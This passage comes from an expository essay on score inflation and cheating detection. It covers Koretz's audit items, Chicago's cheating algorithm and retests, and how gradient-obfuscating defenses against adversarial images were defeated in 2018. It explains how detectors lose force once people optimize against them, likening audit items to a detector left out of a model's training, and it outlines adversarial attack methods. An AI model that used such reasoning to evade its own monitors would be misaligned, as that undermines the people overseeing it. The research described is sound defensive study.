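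Lorence acknowledges that his results don't settle whether the gains were inflated. Suppose pupils at three schools know enough mathematics to earn average scores of 40, 50 and 60, and test preparation adds 15 points at each. The inflated scores of 55, 65 and 75 still correlate perfectly with the deserved ones, even though each is 15 points too high. Lorence's results do count as evidence against inflation so uneven that it changed the ranking of schools substantially. They therefore support using the TAAS to compare schools in a given year, but not to measure how much Texas improved over time.

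Lorence also notes reasons to be careful with NAEP, including differences in sampling, pupils' motivation and how each program defines groups of pupils. He wanted researchers to test whether such differences explain the diverging trends, and Jacob's comparison of individual questions is a partial test of this.

*Texas Gains on NAEP* (Camilli, 2000) has some bearing on the same debate, though it does not defend the TAAS. It compared eighth-graders' mathematics scores in 1996 with fourth-graders' scores in 1992, which roughly follows one group of children over four years. Texas gained 52 points and ranked 17th among 35 states, Guam and the District of Columbia. Only Guam's gain differed from that of Texas by a statistically significant amount. Camilli concluded that "Texas was average."

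Children in Texas were not progressing unusually fast by the national measure. This is consistent with the state's strong fourth-grade results in mathematics, because a state can send better-prepared children into fifth grade and then teach them at an ordinary pace. The finding is not direct evidence about test preparation, but it removes one possible source of support for the TAAS gains.

### Stakes or lax security

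Richard Phelps disagrees with this line of research. He argues that scores become inflated when schools can tamper with a test, whether or not anything important depends on the results. His main evidence comes from John Cannell, a West Virginia doctor who was surprised in the 1980s to find that his low-achieving state had above-average test scores. Cannell surveyed the other states and found that all of them were above the national average in the elementary grades. People called this the "Lake Wobegon effect", after a fictional town where all the children are above average.

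Phelps (2010) points out in *The Source of Lake Wobegon* that schools usually bought and ran these tests themselves. Staff could look at the questions in advance, allow extra time or reuse the same version for years. With one exception, the tests had no official consequences for pupils or teachers. The states' own high-stakes exams often had much stricter security. In South Carolina, for example, teachers could see the commercial test before test day but could not look at the graduation exam.

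Phelps then tried to measure the effect by subtracting a state's lead over the national average on NAEP from its lead on a commercial test. Wisconsin was 20.3 points above average on the commercial test and 14 points above on NAEP, so he counted 6.3 points as inflation. In a regression covering 20 states, those that also had a high-stakes test showed 6.5 points *less* inflation, other things equal. If there were no real relationship, chance would produce a result at least this strong about 9% of the time.

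This regression is weak evidence. It uses four explanatory factors for only 20 states. One factor records whether a state had a high-stakes exam anywhere in its system, usually a different one from the test with suspicious scores, so the regression doesn't show what happens to a test when a state attaches rewards to it. The regression also doesn't support Phelps's security explanation. States with tighter security had slightly more inflation, though the difference was well within chance. Phelps concedes that the regression is a poor test of that explanation, because many states may have described the security of a different exam in Cannell's survey.

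His strongest statistical finding is that states with low NAEP scores had the most inflation, and he suggests that their officials were compensating for a bad reputation. Part of this pattern may come from how he calculated inflation. He subtracted a state's NAEP lead, so a low NAEP score raises the figure unless the commercial scores are equally low.

Phelps's criticisms of the 1991 district study are stronger. Nobody can replicate it without knowing the district or the tests. It was a preliminary conference paper that did not specify the stakes. Teaching may have changed between 1986 and 1990 for reasons unrelated to testing, and tests from two publishers may give different results. The difference between publishers weakens the comparison with Test C, but it matters less for the alternate test, which the researchers wrote to match the district's current test and curriculum.

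He also finds the parallel-form result odd, arguing that if Test B had high stakes, pupils should have tried harder on it than on the researchers' version. But the district published scores for schools, and nothing in the study indicates that third-graders faced any consequences themselves. Teachers could have been under pressure while the children treated both tests the same way.

Much of the disagreement is about what "high stakes" means. Phelps uses the term only for consequences written into laws or regulations, such as a denied diploma or a bonus. Lorrie Shepard, who also worked on the 1991 study, used it for newspaper rankings as well. By Phelps's definition, Cannell's data do show that scores can become inflated without high stakes, but not that this happens without pressure, because by Phelps's own account administrators manipulated the results to advertise them. They had a motive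 in publicity and an opportunity in poor security, the same two conditions that Bevan and Hood identified in English hospitals.

High stakes may improve learning even when they also inflate scores. Phelps cites studies by the economist John Bishop, who found that pupils in places with high-stakes graduation exams did better on separate tests with no stakes. But places that choose such exams may differ in other ways that Bishop's statistical controls missed. The Kenyan trial avoided that problem by assigning the prizes at random, but its estimates were too imprecise to settle whether stakes improve learning.

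Lax security can't fully explain the gains, although it matters and some teachers do cheat. In the 1991 district, pupils did just as well on a version of Test B with new questions. We would not expect that if their teachers had leaked the old questions or corrected the answer sheets. In Texas, the state released the TAAS questions after each exam and wrote new ones that closely resembled them, so a teacher could spend months on similar practice questions without breaking any security rule.

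## How test preparation inflates scores, and audit items that reveal it

*Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) models how permitted test preparation, like the practice questions in Texas, can raise a score more than it raises knowledge. The paper treats a test as a collection of *performance elements*, a deliberately vague term for anything that affects either a pupil's score or the conclusions people draw from it. Solving linear equations is one element, and skill at ruling out wrong answers to multiple-choice questions is another.

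### Test weights and inference weights

Each element has a *test weight*, which is how fast the score rises as performance on that element improves. If the score ζ is some function *f* of a pupil's performance on the elements, π₁, π₂ and so on,

ζ = *f*(π₁, π₂, …),

then the test weight of element *i* is the partial derivative

λᵢ = ∂ζ/∂πᵢ.

An element's test weight is how much the score changes per unit of improvement on that element while the others stay the same. Together, the test weights are the gradient of the score, like the 0.5 and 3 in the toy spam filter.

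Each element also has an *inference weight*, its importance to the conclusion people want to draw. Someone who wants to know how much mathematics pupils have learned will care about algebra but not about multiple-choice technique. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, admit that inference weights are usually too vague to write down as numbers, but a mismatch with the test weights can still be obvious. In a test that one of them examined, coordinate geometry counted for far more than the state's standards warranted because it often appeared incidentally in algebra questions.

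An invented example with exact weights shows how the mismatch inflates scores. Suppose that four topics matter equally, so each has an inference weight of 0.25. The test covers only algebra and geometry, with a test weight of 0.5 each, and leaves out statistics and measurement. Teachers move lesson time to the tested topics. Performance rises by 10 points in algebra and geometry and falls by 6 points in the other two:

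change in score = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10

change in knowledge = 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 10 − 0.25 × 6 − 0.25 × 6 = 2.

Score inflation is therefore 8 points. If performance in the untested topics had fallen by 12 points instead, knowledge would have dropped by 1 point, but the score would still have risen by 10.

When the weights are fixed, as they are here, the general formula is

inflation = Σ (λᵢ − wᵢ) Δπᵢ,

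where *w*ᵢ is the inference weight of element *i* and Δπᵢ is the change in performance on it. Both sets of weights add up to 1 in the example, so an equal improvement in all four topics causes no inflation. If better teaching raised each of them by 5 points, the score and knowledge would both rise by 5.

A small sample of topics can therefore work well when little depends on the score. Pupils who are good at algebra and geometry tend to be good at statistics and measurement too, so a test of the first two gives a fair, if somewhat noisy, picture of all four. High stakes give teachers a reason to raise performance on the tested topics alone, and gains there then stop being a reliable guide to the other topics, even if the questions stay the same.

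Even a test with a question on every official standard would leave out most of what matters, because each topic can appear in many forms. In *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, Ho and Polikoff (2025) agree with earlier work by Koretz and Laura Hamilton that evidence gathered under low stakes can't justify using a test to hold schools accountable. They criticize validating a test for describing individual pupils and leaving later users to check whether it still works when scores have consequences.

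### Reallocation, coaching and cheating

*Reallocation* means moving lesson time toward what the test covers, as the teachers did in the example. It can happen within a subject or between subjects, and it isn't always harmful, because teachers may be dropping material that hardly matters. The pupils in the example did get better at algebra and geometry, but it would be a mistake to conclude that their mathematics as a whole improved as much.

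*Coaching* means concentrating on details of the test that don't matter to the conclusion. Koretz and Béguin's best example involves the Pythagorean theorem, which relates the two shorter sides of a right triangle, *a* and *b*, to the longest side, *c*:

*a*² + *b*² = *c*².

Question writers usually choose right triangles whose sides are all whole numbers, because pupils can't work out most square roots by hand. A preparation book for the tenth-grade test in Massachusetts therefore advised pupils to look for triangles with sides in the ratio 3:4:5 or 5:12:13. A pupil who has memorized these ratios can find that a triangle with short sides of 6 and 8 has a longest side of 10 without knowing the Pythagorean theorem. The same pupil can't find the longest side when the short sides are 4 and 7, because it is √65, or about 8.06, and the triangle fits neither ratio.

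Reallocation makes the total score misleading but leaves the result for each topic accurate. Coaching also makes the result for a single topic misleading, since a pupil who memorized the ratios appears to know the theorem. The two can be hard to tell apart. The same book singled out the rule that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third, because the test often included it. The rule is real geometry, but a pupil who learned it only because it was often tested may know little else about triangles.

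Teachers can also coach pupils to suit the rubrics, the scoring guides that examiners use. Koretz and Béguin quote one teacher as saying, "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't."

*Cheating*, such as correcting pupils' answer sheets, raises scores without improving performance on any element. The model excludes cheating because it doesn't depend on weaknesses in the choice of questions. Reallocation and coaching do depend on such weaknesses, some of which test makers create on purpose. The Educational Testing Service, a large American testing organization, developed templates for writing close variants of a question. Similar questions make it easier to compare scores from year to year. But in a 2004 study with questions from the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, people generally found close variants easier than questions with the same mathematics in a different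 style.

### Hiding an audit inside the test

Koretz and Béguin proposed *self-monitoring assessments*, in which the real test includes *audit items* alongside the ordinary questions. Audit items cover the same subject but avoid the patterns that teachers have learned to expect. Some cover material that the test usually omits. Others present familiar material differently, such as a question on the Pythagorean theorem that provides a calculator and has no whole-number answer. If pupils do unexpectedly badly on the audit items, or if their results on the two kinds of question diverge over time, the ordinary score is probably inflated.

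Putting audit items in the regular test avoids several problems with a separate audit test. Pupils answer both kinds of question in one sitting, so they are less likely to try harder on one kind than the other. The audit can also cover any grade in any year, whereas NAEP covers only three grades and not every year. But audit items, like a detector left out of a model's training, are useful only while nobody is optimizing for them.

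People also have to agree on what the test is supposed to measure. After Congress passed the No Child Left Behind Act, which made states use tests to hold schools accountable, an expert panel considered how to check the states' results against NAEP. The panel decided that "any amount of growth" on NAEP should be enough to confirm growth on a state test, partly because the tests differed in format and difficulty. Koretz and Béguin think this confuses the design of a test with its purpose. Most people who want to know whether children can do mathematics don't care about the format, so they should worry if a gain disappears when the format changes.

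The main technical difficulty is that audit items may be harder than ordinary questions. Suppose that in a test's first year, before teachers know its patterns, pupils get 60% of the ordinary questions and 50% of the audit items right. Two years later, they get 75% and 55%. The gap has grown from 10 to 20 percentage points, and the extra 10 points are probably inflation. If the test makers had added the audit items only in the later year, they would have seen a 20-point gap without knowing how much of it was there from the beginning.

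The usual method of comparing scores across years can't recover the missing starting point. Testing programs repeat some questions, called *linking items*, and treat better results on them as evidence that pupils have improved. If coaching has made the linking items easier, the program builds the inflation into its scale, and audit items added later are misplaced on it.

Including audit items from the start solves this problem, but test makers must then guess which patterns will recur and which ones teachers will exploit. Teachers can also study the audit items once they have seen them. Koretz and Béguin consider this a modest risk if the items have little in common, because teachers gain little by preparing pupils for rare questions. Test makers could also preserve some surprise by giving the items to only a sample of pupils in the first year.

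Rotating sets of audit items keeps them less predictable. In one version, pupils answer three sets in the first year, which puts all three on the same scale. The test makers then use one set a year in turn. Three sets can also cover more patterns than one, but the test makers still have to write all of them before they know how teachers will respond.

If test makers wait a few years before writing audit items, they can read old tests and preparation books and ask teachers what they concentrate on. The audit items will then be better aimed and unfamiliar to everyone. But the test makers lose the common scale, so they can't tell how much inflation built up before the audit began, and inflation is often large in a test's first few years. They can still see whether the gap grows from then on, and whether it is wider in some schools than in others. Koretz and Béguin expected this design to be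 one of the most common.

In a 1998 Kentucky study, Koretz and Sheila Barron had already compared schools to see whether those with fast-rising scores did relatively worse on new questions than on reused ones. They found a modest relationship in three of four mathematics comparisons and none in reading. The new questions probably resembled the old ones too closely to show the full effect.

Koretz and Béguin also describe two compromises. Test makers could include some audit items from the start and add others later, using the early ones to place the later ones on the original scale. This works if scores on the early items haven't been inflated. Alternatively, they could give both audit and ordinary items to pupils in another state, where the test doesn't count, and measure the natural gap there. But schools in the other state would have little reason to help, and their pupils might skip audit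 items that looked difficult. The natural gap would then seem larger than it was, and the audit would underestimate inflation.

### Three trials in New York

New York was a good place to test the idea because its scores were already known to be inflated. In the first three years of a new testing program, the average eighth-grade mathematics score rose nearly seven times as much as the state's NAEP score over about the same period. State officials publicly conceded that the results were misleading, promised to make the tests less predictable and agreed to support research on score inflation.

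In *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (2016), Koretz, Jennings and colleagues tested whether audit items could detect score inflation in fourth-, seventh- and eighth-grade mathematics. They were not trying to measure how much inflation there was.

| Trial | Where pupils met the audit items | Number of audit items | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A separate statewide tryout of new questions | Six per version of the test | Few pupils, who may not have tried hard |
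| B | The real test, in places reserved for tryout questions | Up to four per version | Very few items per pupil |
| C | The real test, after the state had broadened it | More than in A or B | The state's contractor chose the items |

To design the items for trials A and B, the researchers compared New York's standards with those behind NAEP and the Massachusetts tests. They also compared several years of New York's questions to find topics that never appeared and styles that recurred. For example, a standard might cover rotating and resizing shapes, while the questions covered only rotation. They took most of their audit items from other public tests, sometimes with small changes. In trial C, they used questions on standards that New York had never tested.

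The program's first-year tests had no audit items, so the researchers didn't know the natural gap and compared groups of pupils instead. The most important group was the "bubble" pupils, who had scored up to three points below the "proficient" mark the year before. Schools had the most to gain from these pupils, because a small improvement could move them up to "proficient". In earlier research, bubble pupils had made extra progress on high-stakes tests but not on low-stakes ones. So if the audit items worked, the gap between results on ordinary questions and on audit items should have been wider for bubble pupils than for other pupils.

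In fourth grade, the researchers judged seven of the eight versions of the test reliable enough to analyze, and bubble pupils had a significantly wider gap in all seven. In six of them, a difference at least that large would occur by chance alone less than once in a thousand times. Different pupils took each version, so the seven results are close to repetitions of the same experiment.

The effect was weakest in the two versions whose audit items covered material outside New York's standards. Those items were also the most debatable, because teachers could reasonably say that nobody had asked them to teach the material. Pupils from low-income families also tended to have a wider gap, but less consistently. In trial C, where the statistics were strongest, the difference for these pupils was about a third as large as for bubble pupils.

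The audit worked less well in the higher grades. In seventh grade, most of the audit items were barely harder than the ordinary questions, which suggests that they were not detecting score inflation. The researchers had changed little about many of the questions so that any drop in performance would come from the unfamiliar feature rather than harder mathematics, but they recognized that this could make the audit items too similar to the originals. Several of the eighth-grade items failed in trial A, and the researchers replaced them for trial B.

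The small number of audit items also made the results noisy. A pupil's score on four questions depends heavily on luck, and the difference between that score and another may be mostly luck too. The researchers measured this with a *reliability* coefficient, which is 0 when differences between pupils are pure chance and 1 when chance plays no part. They kept versions with a reliability of at least 0.05, a very low threshold, and many in the higher grades barely met it or fell short. These trials could easily have missed real inflation because of the noise.

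Trial C found no evidence of score inflation in one of the higher grades, although its set of audit items was relatively reliable. Pupils did about equally well on the audit items and the ordinary questions, and their scores on the two were strongly correlated. Koretz and colleagues noticed that the ordinary questions had become harder for pupils that year, and they suspect that the state had made the whole test less predictable. If so, the audit items were no longer different enough from the rest of the test to reveal inflation.

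The fourth-grade result is the best evidence that audit items can detect inflation. Its weakness is that it assumes that, without test preparation, the gap would be about the same for bubble pupils as for others. The researchers find this reasonable because many audit items differed only slightly from ordinary questions. The assumption is less safe for pupils near the top of the scale, who get almost everything right. Their gap will be small however their teachers prepared them, so including them could make the bubble pupils' gap look unusually large.

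### Who would want the audit?

No testing program seems to use self-monitoring assessments routinely. The Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education, funded the New York trials with a five-year grant of about $1.6 million. The grant record, *Developing More Effective Test-Based Accountability by Improving Validity Under High-Stakes Conditions* (2011), promised "fully developed and validated tests" for use in accountability systems, but the results it lists are book chapters and journal articles.

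Koretz and Béguin had expected political resistance to audits because everyone in the American system, from teachers to state officials, benefits when scores rise quickly. In the short run, an audit can only confirm those gains or make them look smaller, even if it encourages better teaching over several years. They concluded that governments would have to change their policies or assign the auditing to an independent body with no interest in high scores. New York's officials cooperated only after the inflation had become public.

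The state also tried to reduce the problem by making its tests longer and adding topics it had ignored. Koretz and Béguin doubted that a testing program could rely on this approach alone. An entirely unpredictable test would need a huge supply of new questions and would be hard to compare with the previous year's test.

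## Chicago's algorithm for catching teachers who cheat

Audit items can reveal coaching, but they offer little protection against a teacher who corrects the answer sheets, because that teacher can correct the audit items too. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for this kind of cheating in the pupils' answers. They had every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 7 of Chicago's public schools gave on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills between 1993 and 2000. The multiple-choice test had one reading section and three mathematics sections. After each exam, school staff "cleaned" the answer sheets by erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones, which made it easy for them to change answers.

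### The two signals

Cheating raises a class's scores without teaching the pupils anything, so the gain should disappear the following year unless the next teacher cheats as well. Jacob and Levitt ranked every class from 0 to 1 by its average gain. They followed the same pupils into the next year, ranked their gain again, and computed

SCORE = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)².

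Suppose a class ranks at 0.95 this year, and its pupils rank at only 0.10 the next. Its SCORE is 0.95² + 0.90², or about 1.71. If the pupils had made ordinary progress the next year and ranked at 0.50, the SCORE would be about 1.15. A good teacher's class should look more like the second case.

The other signal is an improbable pattern of answers. Jacob and Levitt estimated how likely each pupil was to choose each answer, given the pupil's background and their scores in other years. They then ranked classes on four measures:

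- how unlikely the class's strangest block of identical answers to consecutive questions was;
- how closely the pupils' answers agreed over the whole test;
- how much that agreement varied from question to question, since changing the same few answers for many pupils makes those questions stand out;
- how often pupils got hard questions right and easy ones wrong, compared with pupils who had the same total score.

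A class's ANSWERS figure is the sum of its four squared ranks. In one class with high values on both signals, more than half the pupils gave the same answers to nine consecutive questions near the end of the test. The class had gained 1.7 grade equivalents, compared with an average of 0.9, and its scores fell the following year.

### Counting the extra classes

An honest class can look odd on either signal by chance. Over most of the range, though, the signals were almost unrelated, so a class with slightly strange answers was hardly more likely than others to have a jump and a fall in its scores. Among the classes with the strangest answers, such jumps suddenly became much more common. Jacob and Levitt attributed the excess to cheating. In simplified form, their estimate is

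cheating classes = classes high on both signals − *N* × *S* × *A*,

where *N* is the number of classes, and *S* and *A* are the shares of honest classes with a high SCORE and a high ANSWERS figure. To take invented numbers, suppose that there are 1,000 classes and that both shares are 3%. Chance alone would put about one class (1,000 × 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.9) high on both. If 12 classes are high on both, about 11 of them have probably cheated, though the formula can't identify which.

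The economists didn't know which classes were honest, so they estimated these shares from classes in the middle of the range. Depending on the cutoffs, they found cheating in 1.1% to 2.1% of classes on any one section of the test, and in 3.4% to 5.6% on at least one of the four sections. They summarized this as at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms a year, or about 200 classrooms.

They call this a minimum partly because they left out milder cheating, such as giving pupils extra time, and partly because the algorithm misses a lot of cheating. In the longer working-paper version of *Rotten Apples* (2002), they altered real answer sheets to imitate a careless cheat, who corrects consecutive answers, and a careful one, who corrects scattered answers. They also imitated a good teacher with an equally large gain.

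| Answers improved | Careless cheats caught | Careful cheats caught | Good teachers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 answers for a quarter of the class | 4% | 2% | About 1% |
| 6 answers for half the class | Over 50% | 34% | 2% |
| 9 answers for the whole class | About 90% | About 90% | Nearly 40% |

The false alarms in the last row matter less than they seem to, because only about one class in 1,000 gained that much.

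The estimate also assumes that the two signals would have stayed almost unrelated among the most unusual classes if no one had cheated, which nobody could check directly. When Jacob and Levitt shuffled pupils into imaginary classes, the algorithm found no cheating. But shuffling also removes honest reasons for similar answers, such as a teacher having spent months on fractions. Jacob and Levitt therefore checked whether the most suspicious questions in the flagged classes tended to cover a single topic, and found no more of this than in other classes.

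### More pressure, more cheating

Until 1996, the district used the scores mainly to tell parents and teachers how a child was doing. It then began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and threatened to replace the staff of schools that didn't improve. It also made low-scoring pupils in grades 3, 6 and 8 repeat the year.

The rule about repeating a year and the probation policy both raised cheating in weak classes. In a class one standard deviation below average, one policy raised the probability of cheating on a given section by 0.65 percentage points and the other by 0.43, compared with an overall rate of 1.1%. Classes one standard deviation above average showed no significant change. Jacob and Levitt attribute the larger increase to the rule about repeating a year in their text, but the coefficients in their table imply that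 it came from probation.

In an early version of the analysis that the Chicago Reporter described, cheating on the reading test rose by 75% in the spring after the district announced its first probation list, but cheating in mathematics, which did not count toward probation, did not rise.

Opportunity mattered as well. Teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat. Cheating was 65% less likely in classes that combined two grades, where a teacher would have needed two sets of correct answers.

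The extra cheating had almost no effect on Chicago's average scores. Jacob and Levitt calculated that even if each additional case of cheating had raised a class's reading scores by two grade levels, the district's average would have risen by only about 0.01 of a grade level. The city's rising scores therefore need another explanation, such as better teaching or test preparation that leaves no strange answer patterns.

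### The 2002 retest

Until then, the evidence was indirect. In spring 2002, Arne Duncan, the head of Chicago's public schools, invited the economists to help choose the classes for the district's annual retests. According to *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002), specially trained staff from the district office gave 117 classes a different version of the exam three to four weeks after the ordinary one. The staff kept the answer sheets under close guard and told the pupils that the result would not affect them.

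The algorithm had less information than before because the following year's scores didn't exist yet. Jacob and Levitt sorted classes into groups using only the current year's gains and answers, and predicted which groups' scores would fall. On the scale used below, a typical pupil gains about 15 points a year.

| Group | Classes | Reading gain, 2001–02 | Reading change on retest | Mathematics gain, 2001–02 | Mathematics change on retest |
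|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and a large gain | 51 | 28.8 | −16.2 | 30.0 | −10.7 |
| Suspicious answers, no large gain | 21 | 16.6 | −8.8 | 17.3 | −10.5 |
| Anonymous tips | 4 | 26.2 | −6.8 | – | – |
| Large gain, no suspicious answers | 17 | 20.6 | +0.5 | 28.8 | −3.3 |
| Randomly chosen (subjects combined) | 24 | 14.5 | −2.3 | – | – |

Lack of effort can't explain the large losses, because the randomly chosen classes also had nothing to gain from the retest and lost only 2.3 points. The classes with large gains but ordinary answers help rule out regression to the mean. If the suspicious classes had only been lucky on the first test, these other classes should have lost about as much.

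Mathematics allows a fairer comparison than reading, although the reading results are more dramatic. The suspicious classes had started with much larger gains in reading, so their scores had more room to drop. The two groups' gains in mathematics were nearly equal, at 30.0 and 28.8 points, and the suspicious classes still lost 7.4 points more on the retest, about half a year's progress.

The averages don't depend on a few extreme classes. Among classes with a large gain and ordinary answers, the biggest loss in reading was seven points. More than 80% of the classes with both warning signs lost more than that.

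The algorithm made mistakes. After the retest, the most suspicious classes still had above-average gains in mathematics, probably because selecting classes with large gains also catches some whose gains were real. None of the four classes that anonymous callers had accused would have qualified for either of the two suspicious groups. Their reading scores fell on the retest, which suggests that the algorithm may have missed some cheating, though four classes are too few to show much.

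Of the four answer measures, getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong best predicted a loss on the retest, doing about as well as the other three combined. Blocks of identical answers predicted losses poorly, even though they look like strong evidence of cheating. Most of the retested classes were already suspicious, so these comparisons may not hold for ordinary classes.

The retest doesn't fully justify Jacob and Levitt's label of "good teachers" for those whose classes kept their gains. It was another version of the same test, so it could detect altered answer sheets but miss coaching on the test's usual kinds of question. Jacob and Levitt cite Jacob's earlier finding that much of Chicago's improvement did not carry over to other tests. They also warn that a large gain may only mean that the previous year's scores were unusually low.

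The district investigated 29 classes, whose scores had fallen by more than a grade equivalent on average. According to the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, the district fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals.

### Once teachers know about the check

The experiment measured the algorithm's accuracy before teachers had much reason to adapt to it. Some might have read about the idea in the Chicago Reporter, which described it while Duncan was still deciding whether to use it, but the district had not yet punished anyone based on the algorithm's results.

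Teachers did know about retests in general. In the mid-1980s, a district researcher, Carol Perlman, compared 23 suspect schools with 17 others, and the suspect schools did much worse when pupils took a second version of the test under tighter control. The district was also running regular retests during the later part of Jacob and Levitt's study. Jacob and Levitt found no statistically significant effect of these retests on cheating, but their records were incomplete. They also knew of only two cases in which the district had punished anyone, so the result is weak evidence about whether retests would deter cheating if punishment were more common.

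The simulations suggest that the algorithm would miss about two-thirds of careful cheats who improved six answers for half the class, which raises the class average by more than half a grade. It would still catch most of those who went much further, so even a detector that misses most moderate cheating can limit how much a teacher dares to cheat. But the simulated careful cheats changed answers at random. A teacher who knew the four measures and planned around them would be harder to catch, and Jacob and Levitt did not simulate one.

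Education Next's *To Catch a Cheat* reported that a preliminary analysis of the 2003 results suggested a decline in cheating, without explaining how it was measured. The firings may well have frightened other teachers into stopping. But if the only evidence was that the algorithm flagged fewer classes, teachers might instead have been cheating more carefully. Another round of retests that included classes not suspected of cheating could have helped distinguish between these explanations.

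By 2018, Chicago was using an untimed computer test that adjusted its questions to each pupil's ability. Pupils in the same class no longer answered the same questions in the same order, so much of the 2002 algorithm wouldn't have worked without changes. The Chicago Board of Education Office of Inspector General's *Administration of CPS High-Stakes Test, Grades 3–8* (2020) looked at other warning signs. A quarter of the tests took at least twice the national average time, and more than 12,000 were paused at least five times. Pausing the test replaced the question on the screen with a new one, and a few pupils and teachers said that some supervisors used pauses to let pupils skip hard questions.

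Unusually large gains were more common on long tests and on those with many pauses. The inspector general warned that this pattern did not establish a cause, and the office confirmed no individual cases of cheating. The pattern is also not evidence that teachers had learned to evade the 2002 algorithm, because the test had changed.

Jacob and Levitt had also suggested having outsiders give the exam, a precaution that doesn't depend on detecting cheating. The inspector general noted in the slides *OIG Performance Review* that mathematics and reading teachers could still be the only people supervising their own pupils' tests, although 20% of their evaluations depended on the pupils' progress.

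## Nine defenses against adversarial images, retested in 2018

Researchers can test an image classifier against an opponent who knows the whole method, which Jacob and Levitt's simulations did not include. They can copy the classifier and its defense, read every weight and design an attack to suit them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) did this in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, testing nine defenses from papers that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and they defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly.

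In a talk about the work, Athalye and colleagues counted 13 defense papers at the conference. They tested all nine whose designers argued, without a mathematical proof, that their defense was secure against a "white-box" attacker, one who knows exactly how the defense works.

### Following the gradient to a wrong answer

To keep an adversarial example close to the original, researchers usually let each pixel value change by at most a fixed amount, ε (epsilon). On a scale from 0 to 1, ε was 0.031 in most of the nine cases, which is 8 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

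The attacker needs the *loss*, *L*, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, calculated the gradient of the loss with respect to the image *x*, but kept only its signs:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*).

The sign of the gradient, ∇ₓ*L*, is +1 where increasing a number raises the loss and −1 where decreasing it does, so every number moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss. In one demonstration, the image classifier GoogLeNet changed its answer when ε was only 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record.

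Such tiny changes work because there are so many of them. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, are 32 by 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 numbers. A simple classifier might multiply each number by either 0.1 or −0.1 and add the results to get a score. Changing one number by 0.031 moves the score by just 0.0031, but changing every number in its harmful direction moves it 3,072 times as much, or about 9.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by less than 0.2.

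Real networks are not this simple, and the gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of an image. A stronger attack therefore takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used a version called *projected gradient descent*:

new *x* = clip(old *x* + α · sign(∇ₓ*L*)).

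The step size is α, and "clip" keeps each number within ε of its original value. With steps of 0.01 and an ε of 0.031, a number that starts at 0.500 might move to 0.510, 0.520 and 0.530, and then stop at 0.531.

### Why a spoiled gradient looks like strength

To test a defense, researchers attack every image in a test collection and report the share that the classifier still gets right. This accuracy is meant to measure robustness, which means that no harmful change exists within the bound. It can overestimate robustness but not underestimate it, because a successful attack proves that a harmful change exists, while a failed attack may have missed one.

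Suppose that a classifier gets 950 of 1,000 ordinary images right, and that harmful changes exist for 900 of those 950. An attack that found all of them would reduce accuracy to 5%. If the defense makes the gradient less useful to the attack, and the attack finds only 150, the researchers will report 80%, the same as for a classifier that really was robust on 800 images.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave this gap a name:

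obscurity = true risk − measured risk.

The true risk is the average loss under the worst change within the bound, and the measured risk is the average loss under the changes a particular attack finds. Uesato and colleagues suggested that many designers had reduced the measured risk without reducing the true risk.

This could happen without the designers cheating. By 2018, attacks with many gradient steps had become the standard test, and Athalye and colleagues noticed that new defenses had since appeared which seemed to withstand these attacks. Some designers had broken the gradient on purpose, because they considered doing so a form of protection. Others had broken it by accident and could easily have taken the high accuracy as a sign that their idea worked.

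### Three ways to spoil a gradient

A classifier's *forward pass* computes an answer from the image, and its *backward pass* works back from the loss to compute the gradient. Athalye and colleagues described three ways a defense can keep the backward pass from producing a useful gradient, and developed or adapted a technique to overcome each.

*Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong, often because the defense includes a step such as rounding. Suppose a defense rounds brightness to the nearest tenth before a classifier multiplies it by 4. A pixel at 0.62 rounds to 0.6 and gives a score of 2.4. Raising the pixel to 0.63 doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero, and an attacker who relies on it won't change the pixel. But raising it to 0.66 would increase the score to 2.8.

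The answer is to use a differentiable stand-in for the rounding, but only on the backward pass. If *g* is the rounding step and *f* is the rest of the classifier, the attacker uses the fact that *g*(*x*) is close to *x* and treats its slope as 1:

gradient of *f*(*g*(*x*)) ≈ gradient of *f*, evaluated at *g*(*x*).

In the example, this gives a slope of 4, so the attacker correctly brightens the pixel. Athalye and colleagues called the method *backward pass differentiable approximation*. The forward pass has to keep the real rounding so that the attacker sees how the actual defense responds. When they used the stand-in on both passes, the attack became much weaker against one defense and failed against another. The approximate gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps, but the errors matter less over many steps.

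*Stochastic gradients* come from defenses that use random numbers. One of the nine resized each image by a random amount and then added a random border. An attacker who calculates the gradient for one size and border gets a change that suits that combination, and the classifier will probably use a different one next time. The attacker can instead average the gradient over many random draws:

gradient of the average loss = average of the gradients.

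This is an ordinary fact of calculus, and Athalye and other colleagues had already used it to make adversarial examples that survive random transformations. The designers of the resizing defense had considered attacks on small sets of fixed patterns, but thought it would be "computationally impossible" to cover a much larger number. The attack only needed to average over a sample of patterns.

*Vanishing and exploding gradients* come from defenses that process the image many times in a loop. The gradient is then a product with one factor for each pass. If each factor is 0.9, the product after 100 passes is about 0.00003, too small to be useful. If each is 1.1, the product is almost 14,000.

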